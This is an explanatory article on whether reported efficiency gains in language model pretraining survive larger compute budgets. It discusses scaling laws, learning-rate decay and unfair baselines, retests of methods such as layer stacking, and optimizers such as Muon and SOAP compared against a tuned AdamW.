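# Do reported efficiency gains in machine learning survive larger training budgets?

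## What an efficiency gain is and how the compute budget enters the comparison

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of making a large language model. A neural network processes a huge body of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The network has millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An algorithm called the optimizer takes the text in batches, calculates how each parameter should change to improve the predictions, and moves it a small step in that direction. The loss is the average prediction error, so lower is better. Developers track training loss on the text used for training and validation loss on text they hold back.

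Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs) or in hours on stated hardware. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, took about 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs to train. Because training can take this much compute, researchers have good reason to look for ways to reach the same loss with less, such as a new optimizer, a different architecture or a better data filter. A paper that proposes one usually compares it with a standard method, the baseline, at a budget available to the researchers. That comparison doesn't establish whether the saving would hold at a budget a hundred or a thousand times larger. This matters for AI forecasting too, because many forecasts rely on estimates of algorithmic progress (the fall over time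 in the compute needed for a given performance), and those estimates add up savings of this kind.

The comparison also depends on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) and the batch size. A method can outperform the baseline because its inventors tuned these settings carefully and left the baseline at its defaults. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) calls this a conflict of interest, because the people who introduce a technique also provide the main evidence for it and control the baselines. The paper cites a list of well over a hundred proposed training methods, most of which hardly anyone uses.

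### How loss falls with compute

Loss falls with compute along a fairly regular curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is a scaling law. The simplest form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute and E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, since text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. With α = 0.15, ten times more compute leaves about 71% of the reducible loss in place.

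Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a version with separate terms for model size and data. With N parameters and D training tokens, they found L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28. Compute is roughly 6ND. If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between N and D, the last two terms merge into a single power of compute with an exponent of about 0.154. The fitted values vary with the data and with how text is split into tokens. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on much smaller models, and the earlier estimates they collect for the constant term E range from 1.68 to 2.01.

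"A larger budget" is also ambiguous in the two-part formula, because it can mean a larger model, more data, or both. By the fitted formula, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.89. A thousand times more compute lowers the reducible loss to 0.43 if the increase goes entirely to data, to 0.57 if it goes entirely to model size, and to 0.31 if both grow by a factor of about 32. More data alone can never lower it below 0.35, because that part depends on the model's size.

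Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model they trained to test the idea, so a run at 8x Chinchilla uses eight times as many tokens per parameter. Testing an optimizer on one small model at 8x Chinchilla shows how it performs over a longer run, but not how it behaves on a larger model.

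### Compute-equivalent gain

Papers report improvements in many units, such as points of accuracy, loss or hours saved. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To calculate it, researchers train the baseline and the new method with the same compute C, then estimate the compute C' at which the baseline would match the new method's result. The gain is C'/C, so if the baseline needs five times as much compute to catch up, the gain is 5x. Both methods have to make the best use of their compute, or the ratio partly reflects poorly chosen settings.

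Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale of the paper that introduced the technique and left open how it would change at other scales. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and the usual single number as one point on it. The gain is scale-invariant if the function is flat and scale-dependent if it rises or falls. When a gain is scale-dependent, its value on small models is weak evidence of its value on large ones.

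Under the scaling law, two methods with the same E and α but different A have a constant gain. If α differs, the gain changes with compute. For example, if the baseline has α = 0.15 and the new method has α = 0.165, a tenth steeper, the gain grows with the 0.1 power of the new method's compute, so it doubles with every thousandfold increase. If the new method's exponent is a tenth shallower instead, the gain halves over the same increase. A 1.4x gain in the laboratory would then fall to 0.7x in a production run a thousand times larger, and the new method would need more compute than the baseline. A difference of a tenth in the exponent is hard to detect from a handful of small runs.

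The methods can also differ in E, the loss at which each levels off. If the new method has the higher E, the baseline overtakes it at some finite budget. If the baseline has the higher E, the new method eventually reaches a loss that the baseline can't match with any amount of compute, and the gain is then undefined, as Gundlach and colleagues note.

### What a gap in loss is worth

Most papers plot loss, so the reader has to get from a gap between two curves to a gain. Write R for the baseline's reducible loss at some budget and g for the gain. The new method has the loss that the baseline would have with g times more compute, which makes the gap

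gap = R·(1 − g^(−α)), or, turned round, g = (1 − gap/R)^(−1/α).

With α = 0.15, a 1.4x gain appears as a gap of 0.049 at a budget where R is 1.0. After a thousandfold increase in budget, R falls to 0.355 and the same gain appears as a gap of 0.017. The speedup is unchanged, but someone who sees the two curves converge might conclude that the method stops working at scale. A gap that stays at 0.05 looks like a modest, steady improvement, but it represents a gain that grows from 1.4x to about 2.75x over the same range.

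| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss | Gap if the gain stays at 1.4x | Gain if the gap stays at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.000 | 0.049 | 1.41x |
| 10x | 0.708 | 0.035 | 1.63x |
| 100x | 0.501 | 0.025 | 2.02x |
| 1,000x | 0.355 | 0.017 | 2.75x |

The accuracy of the conversion depends on the fitted exponent α and the fitted value of E. At R = 1.0, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to a gain of 1.40x with the exponent of 0.154 and 1.74x with the exponent of 0.093. Uncertainty about E matters more when the measured loss is close to E. A measured loss of 2.25 leaves a reducible loss of 0.56 if E is 1.69, but only 0.35 if E is 1.9. With α held at 0.15, the same gap of 0.05 then corresponds to a gain of 1.9x or 2.8x. There is some reason to doubt a gain quoted to two decimal places when it comes from a small gap in loss.

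### Three rules for ending a comparison

Two methods rarely have training curves of the same shape, so which one looks better can depend on when training stops. Three stopping rules are common: training both methods until they no longer improve (convergence), training both to a fixed target and comparing the compute used, or giving both a fixed compute budget and comparing the final results.

An invented example shows how far comparisons at convergence, at a target loss and at a fixed budget can disagree. Method P has a loss of 2.10 + 0.60/√C and method Q a loss of 2.00 + 0.90/√C, where C is days of training on one machine and each value of C is a separate, finished run. At convergence, Q has the lower loss, 2.00 against 2.10. To reach a loss of 2.40, P needs 4 days and Q about 5, so P is 1.27x faster. To reach 2.20, P needs 36 days and Q about 20, so Q is 1.78x faster. P never reaches 2.05.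 With a fixed budget, P has the lower loss at 4 days, the two tie at 9, and Q has the lower loss at 25. All of these results are correct, and a paper could honestly report any one of them.

Comparing methods after training to convergence has a long history in theory and in work on small datasets, but it doesn't measure speed, which is what an efficiency claim is about. It also no longer matches practice, since developers of language models typically go through their data about once and stop well before the loss levels off.

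The fixed target is useful for measuring speed. Dahl and colleagues used it in AlgoPerf, a benchmark that sets an error target for each of several tasks, from speech recognition to translation, and scores a training algorithm by how long it takes to reach the target on standard hardware. The scores depend on how hard the target is, and an easy one favours methods like P. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) defends the AlgoPerf targets as reflecting years of community experience with what counts as a competitive result on those tasks, but nobody has that experience with a new language model at a new scale.

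Comparing methods at a fixed budget is closest to how developers of large models work, since they often know in advance how many chips they will have and for how long. But the comparison yields a difference in loss, which must still be converted into an efficiency gain. The result also holds only for that budget, so a claim about scale requires comparisons at several budgets. The comparison is fair only if both methods were set up to finish training when the budget runs out, which depends mostly on the learning rate schedule.

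### Why the learning rate has to finish its decay

The optimizer estimates each step from a small batch of data, so every step contains noise. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, explain the consequence with a standard bound for a simple, bowl-shaped loss. After t steps at a constant learning rate η, the distance to the best possible loss is at most

(1 − ημ)^t·d² + η·σ²

where d is the distance between the starting parameters and the best ones, μ measures the curvature of the bowl and σ² bounds the noise. The first term shrinks with every step, and shrinks faster when η is large. The second does not shrink with time. It is proportional to η, and only a smaller learning rate brings it down. Hence the usual plan of a high rate at first and a low one later, known as learning-rate decay. Much of the final improvement in loss arrives in the low phase, near the end.

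A run stopped halfway through its schedule therefore misses the improvement that comes as the learning rate falls. *Budgeted Training* (Li, Yumer and Ramanan, 2019) formalizes this. It defines a schedule by the fraction of the budget spent instead of the number of steps, so that the schedule always ends when the budget does, and it recommends the simplest version, a straight line from the starting rate down to zero. One test trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, with a full budget of 200 passes through the data. With the same model, data, optimizer and number of steps, a schedule designed for the full budget but cut off at 10% gave 83.5% accuracy, while the same schedule compressed to fit that 10% gave 90.0%.

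They found an even larger gap between linear decay and a constant learning rate. Linear decay reached 89.2% with a twentieth of the budget, while the constant rate reached 87.7% with all of it. Anyone who combined a new method with linear decay and compared it with a constant-rate baseline could have reported a speedup of more than 20x, even if the method itself had no effect.

Fast early progress also did not reliably predict the final result. AMSGrad, a variant of the Adam optimizer, reduced the training loss quickly at first but did worse than linear decay at every budget Li, Yumer and Ramanan tried. Linear decay's advantage over a more traditional schedule, which cuts the learning rate in a few sudden steps, depended on the budget. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, linear decay led by 30.6% to 20.4% at 1% of the full budget, but both schedules reached 69.3% at the full budget.

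Language models show the same dependence. Hoffmann and colleagues found that quality dropped clearly when they planned the learning-rate decay for a run more than 25% longer than the one they carried out. The losses recorded midway through a long run are therefore higher than a run planned for that length would reach, so a speedup read off the baseline's training curve can be too large. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), for instance, contains a procedure that fits the baseline's loss at each step, finds the step at which the baseline passed the variant's final loss, and divides that step by the length of the baseline's run. If the baseline's learning rate was still high at that step, a shorter baseline run with its own decay would have reached the same loss sooner, and the ratio makes the variant look more efficient than it is. Using a fully decayed baseline, whose learning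 rate finishes its decay exactly when the budget runs out, avoids this error. The outcome of a 2023 retest of six training methods on the language models BERT and T5 depended on whether the baseline was fully decayed.

*IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives a training loss of 3.188 without decay and 3.125 when the last 20% of the same model's training went to decay. With α = 0.15 and E between 1.69 and 1.9, that gap is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.3x to 1.4x, as much as the gain in the worked example. This estimate is rough because all the losses in that comparison are multiples of 1/64, which suggests coarse rounding, and because a run with 10% decay oddly came out worse than one with none.

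How far the learning rate should fall also matters. Many language models ended their decay at 10% of the peak rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues had found very slightly better than decaying to zero. Bergsma and colleagues retuned the peak rate for each schedule. At 20 tokens per parameter, their 610-million-parameter model had 0.77% lower loss with linear decay to zero than with decay to 10%. With decay to zero, 80 tokens per parameter gave a better model than 200 tokens per parameter with decay to 10%, which is a 60% saving in compute, or a gain of 2.5x. But at 2 tokens per parameter, on a smaller model, decay to zero did worse at every peak rate they tried. A team that tested it only on short runs would have rejected it, and Bergsma and colleagues suspect that this is partly why so few had adopted it.

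A fully decayed baseline at every budget normally requires a separate run for each, which takes a lot of compute. The usual alternative is a warmup-stable-decay schedule: the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training and drops at the end. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping one long run at a constant rate and, whenever a finished model was wanted, copying the run and decaying only the copy to zero, so that one run supplies finished models at many budgets. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports that longer runs did better with longer decays, so a decay of fixed length may favour some budgets over others. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that any decay schedule defined in absolute steps falls behind as runs get longer, even if its starting rate is retuned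 each time.

Averaging a model's parameters over recent steps may also remove the noise, without decay. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared a single run that used this averaging and a constant learning rate with separately tuned, fully decayed runs at each length. For a 150-million-parameter model with settings picked at 4x Chinchilla, the averaged model's loss stayed within 0.0051 of the decayed models' up to 32x. If that holds for larger models (they tested none above 300 million parameters), one run could provide a fair baseline at every budget, at least for loss. Loss is not always what the developer ultimately wants to improve, however. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that a model pretrained without decay can do better after later training on example answers, despite its worse pretraining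 loss.

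## Six training methods retested on BERT and T5

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) retested six methods that earlier papers had presented as ways to train language models faster. They gave each method and an ordinary baseline the same amount of computing time, scheduled every learning rate to finish decaying when the time ran out, and compared the finished models. The abstract says that the gains "vanish" against such a baseline, but the detailed results are more mixed. Five of the methods gave no consistent gain at any budget. The sixth, layer stacking, had a large lead in some short runs but lost most of it in longer ones.

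Both test models are small by current standards, and they learn by restoring missing text rather than by predicting the next token. BERT, which had 120 million parameters in 16 layers in these tests, fills in words blanked out of a passage. T5 writes out whole stretches that have been removed. After pretraining each model, Kaddour and colleagues trained it further on example tasks and scored it. They used GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks, for BERT, and Super-Natural-Instructions (SNI) for T5. The SNI score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with a reference answer.

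### How the six methods work

A training step consists of a forward pass, which produces the predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which produces the parameter changes and takes about twice as much calculation. Layer stacking and layer dropping leave out part of the network, selective backprop and RHO loss leave out some examples, and the optimizers Lion and Sophia are supposed to make more progress per step.

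**Layer stacking** starts with a shallow network and deepens it during training. Training a 16-layer model can begin with 4 layers. The algorithm then places a copy of the 4 trained layers on top of the originals, trains the resulting 8, and doubles once more to 16. Steps take less time while the network is shallow. Kaddour and colleagues doubled the depth 3 hours and 7.2 hours into a 24-hour run. If the time per step is proportional to the number of layers, this schedule allows about 55% more steps than training all 16 layers throughout.

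**Layer dropping** keeps the full network but skips randomly chosen layers at each step. It skips none at the start of training, and the probability of skipping a layer rises as training goes on. The probability also rises with depth, from zero for the first layer to nearly one half for the last. At its maximum, the method skips about a quarter of the layers per step on average.

**Selective backprop** runs a forward pass on extra examples, then trains mainly on those with a high loss. An example's chance of selection is its percentile among recent losses, raised to a power β. With β = 1, which worked best in the retest, an example with the median loss has a 50% chance and one at the 90th percentile has a 90% chance. About half of the examples are selected, so filling one batch takes forward passes on two batches' worth. The selected examples then get the usual forward and backward pass.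 If a backward pass takes twice the computation of a forward pass, each update takes the equivalent of five forward passes instead of three, or 1.67 times as much computation. Kaddour and colleagues measured a factor of about 1.7.

A high loss can also mean that an example is garbled or mislabelled, so there is little to learn from it. **RHO loss** (reducible holdout loss) tries to avoid such examples. It subtracts the loss of a second model, trained in advance on separate text, from the current model's loss on each example. Garbled text produces a high loss in both models, so the difference is small, while a large difference means the current model could still learn from the example. The method ranks a large batch by this difference and trains on the highest-ranked examples, which in the main tests were the top half of a batch of 3,072.

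The baseline used AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. AdamW keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter) and divides it by a measure of the gradient's recent size. **Lion**, a rule that came out of an automated search over programs, uses only the sign:

step = η · sign(β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g)

where η is the learning rate, g the current gradient and m its running average. Apart from weight decay, a small steady shrinking of the parameters, every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. **Sophia** also estimates h, the curvature of the loss for each parameter, once every few steps:

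step = η · clip(m / max(h, ε), ρ)

Sophia takes larger steps where the loss is flat and smaller ones where it curves sharply. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the clip keeps each step within a limit set by ρ. Sophia's inventors reported that it was twice as fast as AdamW in steps, compute and time.

### Reference system time

Kaddour and colleagues proposed measuring training budgets in reference system time because the usual units all have problems. Steps take longer with some methods than with others, FLOP counts leave out the time a chip spends moving data in and out of memory, and clock time varies between machines and even between runs on one machine. To calculate reference system time, they measure how long a method's steps take on one fixed machine, averaged over 1,000 steps, and multiply by the number of steps in the actual run. If a step takes 0.3 seconds on the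 reference machine, a run of 100,000 steps counts as 8.3 hours, even if a faster cluster finishes it in two hours.

The reference machine for BERT had a single NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, and the one for T5 had a single A100. Every method got budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours, and the learning rate decayed as a function of reference time. Reference time still depends on the choice of machine, so a method that moves a lot of data could do better on a chip with faster memory.

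### The half-decayed baseline

An invented example shows the error this protocol is meant to prevent. Suppose a baseline and a new method both train for 100,000 steps, with a learning rate that falls linearly to zero at the last step. The baseline takes 10 hours and ends with a loss of 2.50. The new method does less work in each step, so it finishes in 7 hours, with a loss of 2.54. On a plot of loss against time, the baseline is at 2.60 after 7 hours and doesn't reach 2.54 until hour 9, so the new method looks 9/7, or about 1.3, times as fast.

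At hour 7, however, the baseline has completed only 70,000 steps. Its learning rate is still at 30% of the peak, and most of the improvement from the decay is yet to come. Someone with only 7 hours would plan a 70,000-step baseline run, with the learning rate reaching zero at hour 7. Under a scaling law with α = 0.15 and E = 1.69, that run would end with a loss of about 2.54, the same as the new method's, so there is no speedup. The apparent speedup arises because the decay was planned in steps while the results were compared in hours.

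If the new method had ended at exactly 2.50, the comparison would have been sound, because a baseline with a finished decay did need 10 hours to reach that value. But Kaddour and colleagues describe the error for two methods whose final results are only similar, and similar results can come from very different amounts of compute. Their baseline BERT improved only from 77.1 to 78.3 on GLUE when its budget quadrupled, and its 24-hour scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 across three runs. Two models with about the same GLUE score could easily differ by a factor of two in training time. Kaddour and colleagues found comparisons with a half-decayed baseline in the original papers on layer stacking, layer dropping, selective backprop and Sophia.

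### What the retest found

The scores below are averages over three runs. On BERT, Lion and Sophia were unstable in the default number format, so they ran in BF16 instead, with a separate baseline.

| Method | GLUE (BERT), 6h | 12h | 24h | SNI (T5), 6h | 12h | 24h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
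| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | – | – | – |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | – | – | – |
| Baseline in BF16 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.9 | – | – | – |
| Lion | 62.0 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Selective backprop and RHO loss scored below the baseline on GLUE at every budget. After 24 hours of training on web text, the baseline had a validation loss of 2.10, against 2.16 for RHO loss and 2.18 for selective backprop. The methods may pick better examples but spend too much time picking them. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by leaving selection time out of a 12-hour budget, so that each method made as many updates as the baseline. RHO loss, now choosing from batches ten times the normal size, reached a validation loss of 2.19 against the baseline's 2.21, but its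 GLUE score was lower, 77.2 against 77.8. Selective backprop had a loss of 2.23 and a GLUE score of 77.9. The methods therefore gave almost no benefit even when selection time wasn't counted, and with it included, the RHO loss run would have taken about 5.3 times as long as the baseline's.

They did the same for Sophia, leaving out the time it spends estimating curvature, and still saw no speedup on BERT. But the results for the two optimizers are harder to interpret than those for batch selection. Both were close to AdamW on SuperGLUE but trailed it by about six points on GLUE at 24 hours. Lion's 6-hour GLUE scores had a standard deviation of 13.7, which suggests that at least one run went badly wrong. The best Lion settings for BERT were the highest learning rate and weight decay in the search grid, so a wider search might have found better ones. These runs are good evidence that neither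 optimizer was an easy replacement for AdamW here, but weaker evidence of how well either would perform with better tuning.

Layer dropping had a higher training loss than the baseline throughout, on both models. Kaddour and colleagues attributed the method's original success to repeated data. In the paper that introduced it, training made 186 passes over a fairly small dataset, enough for a model to start memorizing its training text and get worse on other text. When Kaddour and colleagues cut their own dataset down until a run made about 180 passes, the baseline's validation loss began to rise, and layer dropping prevented the rise. The method therefore helps when data is repeated, but it gave no benefit when there was enough fresh text to avoid repeats.

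Except perhaps for the optimizers, none of these methods showed a clear gain at the smallest budget, so it makes little sense to ask whether the gain survives a larger one. Layer stacking, by contrast, was the only method with a lower training loss than the baseline at every budget on both models. On T5 it scored 38.9 after 6 hours, more than the baseline scored after 12. Its lead fell from 4.7 points at 6 hours to 0.9 at 12 hours, and at 24 hours the baseline was ahead by 0.6.

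Interpolating the baseline's score between 12 and 24 hours on a logarithmic time scale converts these scores into rough compute-equivalent gains. The baseline would need about 17 hours to reach 38.9 and about 20 hours to reach 39.2. The gain from layer stacking is therefore about 2.8x at 6 hours, 1.7x at 12 hours and 0.7x at 24 hours. Interpolating between two points is imprecise, but the decline is too large to be an artefact of the method.

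On GLUE, layer stacking improved relative to the baseline with longer training, from 0.3 points behind at 6 hours to 0.6 ahead at 12 and 1.1 ahead at 24. The 24-hour lead is no larger than the standard deviation of the baseline's scores, and SuperGLUE shows no such trend, so the improvement may well be chance. Still, the claim that stacking's benefits on downstream tasks "vanish" with longer training rests mainly on the T5 results.

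### How much of the fading is real

The gap in loss probably narrowed because the speedup itself shrank. A constant speedup would also narrow the gap as the budget grows, but by much less. With α = 0.15, about 81% of the gap would remain after a fourfold increase in budget. BERT and T5 stayed the same size at every budget, so only the data term of the scaling law was shrinking, and with the exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for data, 68% would remain. Kaddour and colleagues report that the gap closed almost completely. Shrinking it even to a fifth would take an exponent above 1. The exponents used here come from models that predict the next token and may not carry over exactly, but they would have to be too low by a factor of four or more for a constant speedup to explain the result.

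The benchmark scores are a less reliable guide. On SNI, every method was closer to the baseline at 24 hours than at 6, including those that were behind it. Lion's deficit fell from 13.4 points to 5.8, and Sophia's from 7.5 to 5.4. The originally released T5 model scores 41.0, so the 24-hour baseline, at 39.5, was already near the level where this test stops distinguishing models of this size. This ceiling probably explains some of the decline in stacking's lead, but it can't explain why the lead became a deficit at 24 hours, a change larger than the variation between runs.

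The larger problem is the narrow range of budgets. The longest run was only four times as long as the shortest, and all used the equivalent of one graphics card. A trend over a fourfold increase is weak evidence about a thousandfold one, and Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for much longer training. They defend the range partly by arguing that an efficient method should work on small budgets in particular. That is reasonable for someone with one graphics card, but it is irrelevant to large runs. They also never varied model size, so a larger budget always meant training the same network on more data.

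### Layer stacking at larger scale

In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) set out to test whether such gains survive more training, citing the debate that the retest had started. They first compared four ways of creating the new parameters when growing a network: copying old ones, computing them from old ones with a learned formula, setting them to zero, and drawing them at random. They used each to add layers and to widen existing ones, growing a model from 400 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Copying whole layers worked best, with a speedup of 49.1% over training the large model from scratch. All four ways of widening were slower than training from scratch.

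The speedup is the compute used to train from scratch divided by the compute used with growth, minus one, where the compute with growth includes training the small model. A speedup of 49.1% is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.49x. At 7 billion parameters, the stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that the ordinary model reached with 300 billion, a gain of 1.55x. The gain at 3 billion parameters was about the same. So the gain did not shrink with model size, at least up to 7 billion parameters, which is about 60 times the size of the BERT model in the retest.

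The gain from stacking did shrink with more data. Du and colleagues trained a model of 410 million parameters on 750 billion tokens, nearly 100 times the amount that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The gain was 1.53x at 400 billion tokens and 1.31x at 700 billion, which means stacking had saved about 139 billion tokens at the first point and 166 billion at the second. The saving grew by only 27 billion tokens while the ordinary run grew by 300 billion. That looks much more like a fixed saving made early in training than a lasting increase in speed, and the gain from a fixed saving falls towards 1x as the run gets longer. Du and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion by fitting a logarithmic curve to the difference in loss, which predicted a continuing advantage beyond 8 trillion tokens. But a small remaining gap in loss is compatible with a declining gain, and 8 trillion tokens is more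 than ten times the length of their run.

These baselines also never finished their learning-rate decay. Du and colleagues write that they planned each run for a large number of tokens and trained until more urgent jobs took over the machines. The stacked models had unfinished schedules too, so this isn't quite the error from the retest. If the schedules had the same length, the stacked 7-billion-parameter model was at an earlier point in its decay after 194 billion tokens than the ordinary model after 300 billion, which would if anything count against stacking. The bias could still go either way, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the lead would remain after both models had finished their decay.

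### Later tests with finished schedules

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, come closer to a fair baseline. They used a warmup-stable-decay schedule that ended at a tenth of the peak rate, and tuned the peak separately for each model size. Over more than 450 runs, some of them on other ways of reusing a trained model, they varied how long the small model trained before growth and how long the large one trained afterwards. The final loss fitted the formula

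L = E + A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃·log D₁)

where D₁ is the number of tokens before growth and D₂ the number after. More training before growth gives the large model a better start, which is the D₁^(−α₁) part. It also makes the exponent on D₂ smaller, so the large model improves more slowly from there. Liew and Kato found larger gradients in models that had trained for longer before the change, which they take as a sign that the parameters have settled into a part of the loss surface that is hard to leave.

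They then compared a model grown by stacking from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. At small token budgets, the grown model had the lower loss for every value of D₁, but its loss levelled off and the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it. The comparison favoured stacking because it counted only the tokens after growth and left out the compute used to train the small model. The growing disadvantage of starting from a long-trained model is less certain at very high ratios of tokens to parameters. When Liew and Kato trained a grown 15-million-parameter model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, the differences became too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

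Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, studied widening instead of stacking, in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. They gave every run a decay phase proportional to its budget, so no result comes from the middle of a schedule. Their method multiplies the small model's parameters by 0.4, fills the new positions with zeros and adds random noise to all the parameters. It beat training from scratch mainly at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, and the advantage shrank with longer training. Doubling the number of parameters was the most reliable choice, and beyond some growth factor, starting from the small model did not help. They tested only 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, so the exact point where the advantage ends depends on their fitted curves.

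They also tested Net2Net, an older method that widens a network without initially changing its output. On language models at the largest budgets, training from scratch beat Net2Net by the end of the run, once the learning rate had decayed. This result is consistent with the retest.

Not all recent results suggest that efficiency gains fade with larger training budgets. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports 1.29x faster training and better reasoning scores for gradually deepened models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, though two model sizes don't establish a trend. The most favourable evidence comes from *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), in which Chen, Vegesna and colleagues increased model size and data together, trained a separate model for each budget, and tuned the settings separately for each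 architecture. Their best model copies its middle layers once, between one half and four fifths of the way through training. Its gain over a standard network rose from 1.30x at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.55x at 10^20.

Most of that gain comes from other changes to the model rather than from growth. The model is deeper than the standard one, rescales the signal between groups of layers, and adds back an earlier layer's output. Compared with a model that has these changes but isn't grown, the gain was 1.09x at the small budget and 1.16x at the large one, a rise of about 3% for each tenfold increase in compute. Chen and colleagues also trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters, at eight times the largest budget used for their fits. Its loss was slightly better than predicted, and they estimated its total gain at 1.8x. They trained no standard model at that budget, so the estimate depends on extrapolating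 the standard model's curve. Their projection of 2.7x at 10^25 FLOPs extends the same curves by almost four more orders of magnitude.

This rising gain is compatible with the fading ones, because the budgets grew in different ways. In the retest, the 750-billion-token run and the experiments of Liew and Kato, a model of fixed size got more and more data. Chen and colleagues kept the ratio of data to model size constant, at 5 tokens per parameter for the standard network and 7 to 8 for the grown ones. These ratios are well inside the range where Mallik and colleagues found growth useful. Chen and colleagues also deepened the network late in training, whereas Du and colleagues did so after the first 10 billion tokens of a run of 300 billion or more. A developer who trains a model of the most efficient size for its budget may therefore get a small gain from growing the network, and that gain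 may hold or even rise with the budget. Many developers instead train a small model for much longer, because it is cheap to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, which is close to the conditions under which the gain from stacking was falling.

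## New optimizers against a well-tuned AdamW

Developers can swap the optimizer without changing the model or the data, so a better one would be an easy way to save compute. Since 2023, papers have claimed speedups over AdamW of 1.4x (for SOAP) to 2x (for Sophia, Muon, MARS and several others). The retest on BERT and T5 found no such speedup for Sophia or Lion, but its tuning was too limited to settle the question. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reports a much more thorough test, in which AdamW and ten rivals were each tuned separately. The best rivals, including Muon and SOAP, did save compute, but less than most of the papers claimed. Their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4x for a model with 130 million parameters to 1.1x for one with 1.2 billion.

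### How AdamW, Muon and SOAP update a weight matrix

Most of a language model's parameters belong to weight matrices, grids of numbers that convert the list of numbers entering a layer into the list leaving it. After each batch, the optimizer turns the gradients for each matrix's entries into a step.

AdamW treats every entry separately. For each parameter w it keeps two running averages, m of the gradient g and v of the squared gradient:

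m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v makes a parameter with consistently large gradients move about as far as one with consistently small gradients. The rule does not account for the fact that the entries of a matrix act together.

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, with singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, the columns of U are the matching directions in its output, and the singular values on the diagonal of Σ give each pair's strength. A few pairs usually dominate. Muon sets all the singular values to roughly 1, so its step is close to UVᵀ and weak directions move about as far as strong ones. An exact decomposition would be slow, so Muon approximates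 UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iteration. Each round changes every singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1.

SOAP applies AdamW's rule along different axes. It tracks how the rows of the gradient matrix vary together, and likewise the columns, and derives the axes from these statistics. It rotates the gradient onto those axes, applies the Adam rule, and rotates the step back. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) show in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that without averaging over past gradients, SOAP's step is approximately UVᵀ, the same as Muon's.

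A small invented example shows how Muon and SOAP differ from AdamW. Suppose a two-by-two weight matrix has the same gradient at every step, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). All four entries of the gradient are positive, so AdamW changes all four weights by the same amount. For the input (1, −1), these changes cancel and the layer's output stays the same, although a step along the gradient would have changed it. Muon and SOAP both take a step proportional to the identity matrix, which changes the output for (1, −1) as much as for (1, 1).

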